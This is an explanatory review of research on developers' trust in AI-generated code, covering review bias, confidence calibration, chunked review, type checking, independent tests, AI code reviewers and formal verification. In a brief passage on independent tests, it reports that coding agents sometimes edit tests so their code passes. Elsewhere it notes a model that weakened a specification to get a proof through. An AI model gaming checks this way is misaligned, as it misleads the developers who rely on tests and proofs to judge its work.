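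AI help doesn't always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 211-person trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without it. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Developers can also understand code when an agent wrote most of it. Two of the developers Latif and colleagues watched navigated generated code as quickly as if they had written it, because their teams had instructed the agent to use a familiar structure.

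### Do reviewers judge code more harshly when they think AI wrote it?

Reviewers say they trust AI-written code less than human-written code. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. For human pull requests, 52.7% reported high or very high initial trust, compared with 15.5% for AI ones. If they couldn't resolve a doubt in time, 19.4% said they would block a human pull request and 43.9% said they would block an AI one.

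These answers don't show that the reviewers are unfair, because the two kinds of pull request may differ in quality. To find out whether people are prejudiced against generated code, researchers have to show them the same code and change only the label.

In an experiment with 385 participants, Singh and colleagues labelled a proposed revision as human-written or AI-written, independently of whether it was correct. The label had no statistically supported effect on participants' decisions. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but the result counts against a strong prejudice.

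Rahman and colleagues review two smaller experiments. In 2020, Huang and colleagues found that 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author. The machine was an automated repair tool that predated today's language models, so this result is mainly of historical interest. Tang and colleagues told some of their 28 participants that a language model had written the code they were repairing. Those participants put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that people in the same study could not reliably recognise generated code without being told. If a label makes people check more carefully and find more faults, the extra distrust is useful.

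Prejudice against AI is easier to demonstrate outside programming. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which people trusted content less after learning that AI had made it. In another study, people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and meaningful when they were labeled as AI-made. Code may differ because a reviewer can test whether it works, whereas part of a painting's value may come from a person having made it.

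Developers may also care who wrote a change because they want someone to be accountable for it, even if the code is correct. Of Rahman and colleagues' respondents, 29.3% said unclear ownership would make them pause their review of an AI pull request, compared with 14.6% for a human one. Many projects' policies reflect the same concern.

### Other signs of excessive distrust

Some developers probably still judge generated code by models they tried long ago. The best score on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months. Even allowing for the benchmark's faulty tasks, a developer who gave up on agents before that rise would now expect far too little of them. However, experience with older models is still a fair guide to some faults. For example, the lowest measured rate of invented package names was almost the same in 2026 as in 2024.

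Developers may also hold generated code to a standard that human code doesn't always meet. When maintainers reviewed human code that their own projects had already merged, they accepted only 68% of it. A developer who rejects an agent because it makes mistakes could first consider how many a colleague would have made on the same task, and how easy those would have been to find.

Finally, large companies depend on generated code. Borg (2025) cites announcements from Microsoft, Meta and Google that roughly a third of their new code was AI-generated. LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, describes a study of 3.52 million changes at an unnamed technology company. By March 2026, AI had written more than two-thirds of the submitted lines whose origin was known. Companies would probably not use this much generated code if it were mostly useless.

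But these companies still scrutinize the code. At the company LeadDev describes, AI-generated changes prompted 1.92 times as many review discussions that blocked a merge, and 1.39 times as many comments. A company can get a lot of value from generated code because its reviewers keep finding faults in it, so its heavy use of the code is poor evidence that less scrutiny would be safe.

### What calibrated trust would require

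To calibrate their trust, developers need to know how often generated code is right on each kind of task. Personal experience is a slow way to find out. If an agent gets 70% of a certain kind of change right, there is about a 15% chance that it will get at least nine of the first ten right, and a developer might then conclude that it is 90% reliable. A team could collect more results by recording which generated changes later needed repair, but it would have to start over, at least partly, whenever it switched models.

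The faults developers notice are also a biased sample, so developers who judge a model only by those faults will trust it too much on the tasks where faults are hardest to see.

Developers could save themselves this work if models could say how likely their code was to be right. Calibration has an exact meaning here. A model is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives a confidence of *p*, a share *p* are correct:

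P(correct | confidence = p) = p

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes two common measures of how far a model falls short of this. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model gives 100 programs a confidence of 90% and 70 of them work, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better, and the score for these 100 programs is 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25.

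A calibrated model can still be unhelpful. If this model gave all 100 programs a confidence of 70%, its calibration error would be zero and its Brier score would improve to 0.21, but a developer wouldn't know which 30 programs to check. A useful confidence score also has to be higher for programs that work than for those that don't.

In a 2025 paper, Spiess, Gros and colleagues tested several code models, all now old, and found that most were poorly calibrated until the researchers adjusted their confidence scores using known results. Current models may do better. But most such research compares confidence with whether code works, not whether it is secure, according to *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026). A model could be right to be 95% confident that a login page works even if the page lets attackers in. Until a team has compared a model's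 confidence with results on the team's own kind of work, that confidence is a weak reason to skip a check.

### Where distrust is excessive, fitting or insufficient

Distrust is probably excessive when a mistake would be obvious and do little harm. A developer gains very little safety by refusing to let a model write a script for resizing photographs, or by reading every line of one that will run once on copies of the files. The same goes for large, repetitive edits if strong tests compare the new program with the old one. Rejecting code only because AI wrote it is also excessive when its contributor has tested it and can explain it, unless the project has a legal reason to refuse it.

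The caution developers express in surveys seems about right for changes that affect several modules, because agents still fail many of these tasks. The same caution suits billing and other code where a rare mistake does a lot of damage. Developers should be equally suspicious of new package names, but checking where a package came from takes only a minute.

Developers seem to distrust generated code too little when they can't easily recognise a fault. Security is the clearest case, because developers in experiments often believed that insecure code was safe. In an unfamiliar language, even a developer who reads every line may not know what a mistake looks like. Reviewers are also more likely to approve a faulty change when it is long or complex, even if they distrust such changes in principle.

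## What makes generated code cheaper to check?

Developers have less checking to do when a compiler, an existing set of tests or a proof checker can do part of it. Other remedies mainly move the work, because someone must first write the tests, instructions or specification that the code has to satisfy. This can still save effort if many later changes use them. Every remedy misses some kinds of fault. In one benchmark, the best AI reviewers found about a third of the known faults, and a formal proof can succeed even when the program does the wrong thing.

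### Splitting a change into smaller pieces

In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (June 2026), Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues asked 17 developers what makes agents' changes hard to review and had them design something better. All the participants used AI coding tools at least weekly and had reviewed generated changes to three or more files. They wrote down 64 problems, sorted them into groups and voted on which groups were dangerous. Trust received 12 of the 17 votes, lack of control received five, and code quality received none.

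One trust problem was that agents present all their code with the same confidence. When a change mixes routine code with code that is little better than a guess, the reviewer can't tell which is which and has to read everything equally carefully. Participants also complained that agents didn't explain their choices, picked the wrong versions of packages, and sometimes reversed a confident answer as soon as someone challenged it.

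Heander and colleagues conclude that trust is the central problem, and the vote supports them. But when they sorted the notes by topic, the most common topics were broken code (13 notes) and code that missed the developer's intent (8). They set both aside as problems to solve when generating code, which made it easier for trust to rank first.

Seven participants returned to design a way of reviewing, which has three levels:

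1. **Overview.** Diagrams show which parts of the program the change affects, and a guided tour explains the reasons for it.
2. **Files.** The tool marks risky files and lines, counting those that developers have rarely changed before as riskier. A second model flags possible faults in red, yellow or green.
3. **Chunks.** The tool splits the change into the smallest sets of edits that can go in without breaking the build or the tests.

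Suppose the online shop's agent switches prices to cents and also tidies up some unrelated code. Chunks would separate the two changes, so the reviewer could approve the tidying quickly and concentrate on the prices. The broken revenue report wouldn't appear in any chunk, because the agent never edited it. The overview might reveal the problem if its diagram showed where prices are used.

The researchers showed an animated demonstration to 43 developers, who rated the chunks highest, at 3.91 out of 5, and the overview lowest, at 3.50. Of these developers, 63% expected the tool to make reviewing less effort. None of them had used it on a real change, and about a third had taken part in the earlier workshops, so this is evidence that developers like the idea and not that it saves time. (The researchers had to throw out another 54 responses because a language model appeared to have written them.)

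In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, reviewers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. This is the better reason to expect small changes to help, although a short change can still be complex, as the one to "get_price" was.

### Types and static analysis

A type tells the computer what kind of value something is, such as a number or a piece of text. The shop's price fault went unnoticed partly because dollars and cents were both plain numbers. The developers could have given each its own type:

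```python
def get_price(item) -> Cents:
    return item.cents

def item_value(item) -> Dollars:
    return get_price(item)   # error: expected Dollars, got Cents
```

Python ignores these type labels when it runs the program, but a separate type checker reads them and reports the error within seconds, even if the agent never opened the file. This is one of the few remedies that reduce the work of checking code, because someone has to define the types only once and the checker then applies them to every later change.

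Types can't catch a wrong value of the right type. For example, a fee counted from the wrong day is still an amount in cents. Type checking may also stop at the edge of a repository. The shop's mobile app receives "1250" from the server as a bare number, so a checker that covers only the server's code won't find the fault in the app.

Type checking is a form of static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it. Other tools look for calls to functions that don't exist or variables that the code uses before giving them a value. To avoid missing errors, these tools often have to report code that would never fail in practice. Language models are better at ignoring irrelevant details, but their explanations can be wrong.

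Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, combined the two. A model answered a question about some code, the researchers' system turned its explanation into logical statements, and an analysis tool checked whether those statements supported the answer. One of their examples of faulty reasoning is a loop that keeps going while this condition holds:

```c
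str[i] != 0 && i < len
```

The program reads the character at position i before checking that i is inside the text. If the loop starts beyond the end, the program reads memory it shouldn't. In several runs, Gemini classified this as safe because it detected the check but not the incorrect order.

The system confirmed the model's reasoning for 13 of 20 errors involving variables without a value. It also caught six of the eight wrong answers the model gave about whether two pieces of code do the same thing. But the researchers left checking the model's statements against the code for later work, so the system could approve an answer if the model misdescribed the code and then reasoned correctly from the mistake. The Gemini models they used are now old, which probably affects the number of mistakes to catch more than it affects the checking.

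### Tests that don't depend on the code

An agent that writes both the code and its tests may build the same misunderstanding into both. Someone who writes the tests from the request, without looking at the code, is less likely to repeat the mistake. For example, a volunteer working from the rule "charge for each open day after the due date" might well test a Sunday return, which would reveal that the late-fee code wrongly started counting on the due date.

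The volunteer could ask a second agent to write the tests, but two agents that receive the same vague request may misread it the same way. Preventing the first agent from editing the tests also helps, since agents sometimes change tests so that their code passes.

Independent tests reduce how much code people have to read, but somebody has to decide what the right answer is in each case, which can take as long as reading the code. Developers can then rerun the tests after every later change with almost no effort, so the tests are most useful for code that will keep changing. Code that passes still needs review, because maintainers in METR's experiment would have refused about half of the solutions that passed the projects' own tests.

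*VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, October 2026) examined whether agents' pull requests come with evidence that someone tested the change. It compared 1,454 agent pull requests from the AIDev dataset with human ones, pairing each with one from the same repository, within 90 days and as close in size as possible. Its tool searched each pull request for four kinds of work and for a matching check. The table gives the share of relevant cases in which the tool found the work but no check.

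| Work in the pull request | Matching check | No check found, agents | No check found, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated requirement | Evidence that the change meets it | 64.8% | 74.0% |
| A change to the whole system's behaviour | A test of the whole system | 56.8% | 70.1% |
| A change to how modules connect | A test of the modules together | 61.2% | 64.5% |
| A change to the logic inside a module | A unit test | 42.3% | 48.4% |

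Dautovi and Wu had predicted that agents would do worse, but the agents did better on every row, although the difference for connections between modules could be due to chance. The tool isn't reliable enough to settle the question. A language model judged the first three rows, and the researchers had required in advance that the tool agree with human labels at least 80% of the time. It agreed between 4% and 60% of the time, depending on the row. The two human labellers also agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance.

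A fixed rule decided the unit-test row, so the wording of a pull request couldn't affect it. Agents' changes had a matching unit test 6.1 percentage points more often than people's. That difference disappeared when Dautovi and Wu adjusted for the pull request's size, whether it linked to a reported issue and whether it included tests, but a gap remained on the three rows that the model judged. Agents linked to an issue in 29.7% of cases and people in 11.6%, so the model may have scored pull requests higher for being well presented, a mistake human reviewers could also make.

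By the simplest measure, which needs no judge, 32.5% of pull requests from the 2025 agents included tests, compared with 23.7% of the human ones. This count doesn't show whether the tests were any good, and the rule for unit tests accepts an existing test based on its file name, without establishing that it exercises the changed code. The shop's revenue report also had a test, but it didn't catch the price fault.

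### Instruction files

An instruction file makes code easier to check only indirectly. If the shop's file has a rule against changing the meaning of a value that the app reads, an agent may avoid the fault, and a reviewer who doesn't know the rule can check the change against it. The reviewer still has to do so, because the agent may have ignored the rule or never read it. The evidence so far is discouraging, since such files barely change success on benchmarks and an outdated file can mislead an agent.

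Someone also has to write the file and keep it current, so it moves work from reviewing to documentation. A team can often do better by turning a rule into an automated check. The shop could add a test that fails if the server's real reply differs from the one the app expects, such as when "price" changes from 12.50 to 1250. The file is still useful for rules that can't be checked this way, such as a preference for simple code.

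*The Case for Vibe Modeling* (Chakraborty, Mittermaier and Michael, 2026) proposes that the language model first produce something like a diagram of the program, which the developer reviews before the model writes any code. The evidence is weak because it comes from a survey of 17 students about imaginary projects. Seven of them rated the idea, and five of those placed it above the midpoint for checking generated code. A diagram is quicker to read than code, but the developer now has to check both that the diagram is right and that the code follows it.

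### Review by a second model

Many teams now have a model review each pull request before a person does. The model reads the change, and often other files, and leaves comments. According to Heander and colleagues, GitHub reports that Copilot does more than one in five code reviews on the site.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested how many real faults such reviewers catch, using 174 faults that developers had reported and fixed in Python projects. The researchers traced each fault to the pull request that introduced it, gave that pull request to AI reviewers, and checked whether any comment identified the fault. The best two systems, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about 33% of the faults and nearly half of the most serious ones. Both criticised and revised their own reviews before submitting them, which improved the results for all four models tested. Google's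 commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1% of the faults.

People had merged every one of these pull requests with the fault inside, so a reviewer that caught a third of the faults would still help. However, the researchers had removed faults that a reviewer couldn't spot from the change alone, which would exclude many of the cross-module faults that are hardest for people. The tasks also came from SWE-bench Verified, and some models have seen its solutions in training. GPT-5.2 is about a year old, so current models may find more.

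False alarms matter as much as missed faults, because someone has to read them. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) measured both kinds of error for a review tool of the same name and for Claude Code. The table shows these results alongside those for Gemini Code Assist.

| Reviewer | Known faults or issues found | Comments worth reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Code Assist (Pereira and colleagues) | 8% | 78% were useful |
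| OpenCodeReview, with various models | 12–20% | 25–38% matched a known issue |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max | 23–29% | 7–8% matched a known issue |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% | 16% matched a known issue |

Pereira and colleagues accepted any sensible suggestion as useful, whereas a comment in the other study had to match an issue on a list, so a correct comment about something else counted as a false alarm. The true share of false alarms in that study is probably lower than its figures imply. Even so, with the configurations that found the most issues, developers had to read about 13 comments for each match, compared with three or four with OpenCodeReview. OpenCodeReview removes a comment only if the code change itself contradicts it, which reduces false alarms without discarding comments that depend on other files.

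In the invented large-project task, an AI reviewer that caught a third of the faults the developer missed would cut the expected time from 134 minutes to about 112, before counting the time spent on its comments. It would save time overall only if the developer could deal with those comments in less than 22 minutes.

False alarms are much rarer in some uses. Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model search open-source projects for security holes. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 reports that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% described real holes, but only 62.4% described holes that were in fact high or critical. The model was searching existing code rather than reviewing new changes, and nobody knows how many holes it missed.

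A model can also look for faults that other automatic tools tend to miss. Many of those tools detect only crashes or errors, and a program can charge the wrong fee without causing either. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2, 2026) compares four ways of using language models to find such faults, and the simplest methods worked best.

AI review makes sense as an addition to human review. A clean report from a reviewer that misses two-thirds of the faults is a weak reason to skip reading the change. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) also found that people and models tended to raise different points, and that the reviewing agents solved about 40% of the tasks. Pereira and colleagues likewise recommend that AI reviewers assist people and not decide what to merge.

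### How formal verification works

Tests try a program on some inputs. Formal verification proves that the program meets a requirement on every input the requirement covers. A specification states the requirement in precise mathematical language, and a proof shows in a series of logical steps that the code meets it. A program called a checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before.

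Suppose the library has this three-line function. It takes two dates as day numbers, so a book might be due on day 100 and come back on day 103.

```python
def late_fee(due, returned):
    days_late = returned - due
    return max(20 * days_late, 0)   # max picks the larger value
```

A volunteer writes the specification "the fee is never negative". The proof is short. The function returns the larger of two values, one of which is 0, so the result can't be below 0. Once the checker accepts the proof, the volunteer knows that no pair of dates can produce a negative fee.

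Suppose the model had written "due - returned" by mistake. Returning a book three days late would be free, and returning it three days early would cost 60 cents. The fee would still never be negative, so the same proof would succeed. Both versions meet the specification because it leaves out most of what the volunteer wanted.

A better specification would be "if the book comes back after the due date, the fee is 20 × (returned − due), and otherwise it is 0". The proof has two cases:

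- If the book is late, 20 × days_late is above 0, so "max" returns it.
- If it isn't, 20 × days_late is 0 or less, so "max" returns 0.

No valid proof exists for the version with the dates swapped, so the checker would reject any attempt. This specification describes the original function completely, but it is wrong because, like the function, it ignores the Sunday closing. As a result, a member who returns a book on Monday that was due on Friday pays 60 cents instead of 40, even though the proof is valid.

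Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software because experts had to write the proofs. Language models can now do much of that work, and their hallucinations do little harm here. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Developers therefore don't need to read the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

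In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal verification company. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any crash it.

The team turned these tests into specifications. A fuzz test checks only the inputs it tries, but the proof shows that the program does not crash on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs cover 239 of the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's Russian-language report, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), says the proofs run to about 180 million lines. It also says that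 Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, that let certain input overflow the program's memory.

This project reduced the work of checking without shifting it to writing specifications. "The program must not crash" is a sensible requirement for almost any library, and the fuzz tests already existed, so nobody had to write 123 separate descriptions of what the libraries are for. A team could do the same for generated code that has fuzz tests.

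But the proofs leave out most of what users want from a library. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failures of checks built into the code. A library that confused days with months could still pass, and so would the late-fee function with its dates swapped. The proofs also apply only to the parts of each library that the tests reach, and only to a mathematical description of a RISC-V chip running Linux. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 chips, whose instructions are harder to describe. A week later, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) announced a proof that covers an x86 program from start to finish.

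Claude could prove more when it had a detailed specification. OpenNET reports that Claude proved the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows the published standard. Few business programs have such a detailed standard to check against.

### Who checks the specification?

If the model writes both the code and its specification, someone has to check that the specification describes the intended behavior. *TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026) tested a fully automatic system. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, translated ten short Python functions into a language that a prover can process and added a specification to each. If the prover reported an error, the model could try again, up to ten attempts in all.

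Nine of the ten functions passed. The system couldn't prove the tenth, bubble sort, which is a sorting method that beginners learn. Of the nine that passed, those with simple choices took 1.5 attempts on average, and those with the more difficult kind of loop took 5.5. About half of the errors came from gaps in the model's knowledge. For example, it referred to parts of the prover's library that don't exist.

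A stronger model would surely prove more, but better proofs wouldn't fix the problem that the model based each specification on the code. If the code had contained the library's Sunday fault, the specification might well have contained it too. The model also tended to use the simplest specification when it couldn't prove a more complex one. For binary search, a way of finding a value in a sorted list, the proof succeeded after the model replaced decimal numbers with whole ones, so it didn't quite apply to the original function.

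*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects more recent examples. In one, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the description from the paper that introduced the method etcd uses. The result passed every automatic check but bore little resemblance to etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored near 100% for correct form but about 46% for matching the real program.

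Tolmach and Klaus also describe a tool that translates mathematical claims into formal language. Researchers gave it the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5, or 45). The tool added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated claim applied to nothing, and a prover could prove it. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification and benefits if customers think they need expert help, but their examples come from other people's research.

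A team can find some of these mismatches with little effort by running the formal specification and the real program on the same inputs and comparing the results. The comparison won't show whether either does what users need, so a person still has to read the specification. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) gives an idea of how much reading that can mean. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, used AI agents to prove security properties of the software library behind the Signal messaging app, with people guiding and approving the specifications. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust.

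Some of those 26,000 lines describe how the chip works, and other projects could reuse them. The rest are specific to Signal, and checking them takes someone who understands both security and formal language. That is worth the effort for an app whose users depend on its secrecy. The specification for the library's late-fee function is about as long as the code, so a volunteer might as well read the code carefully instead.
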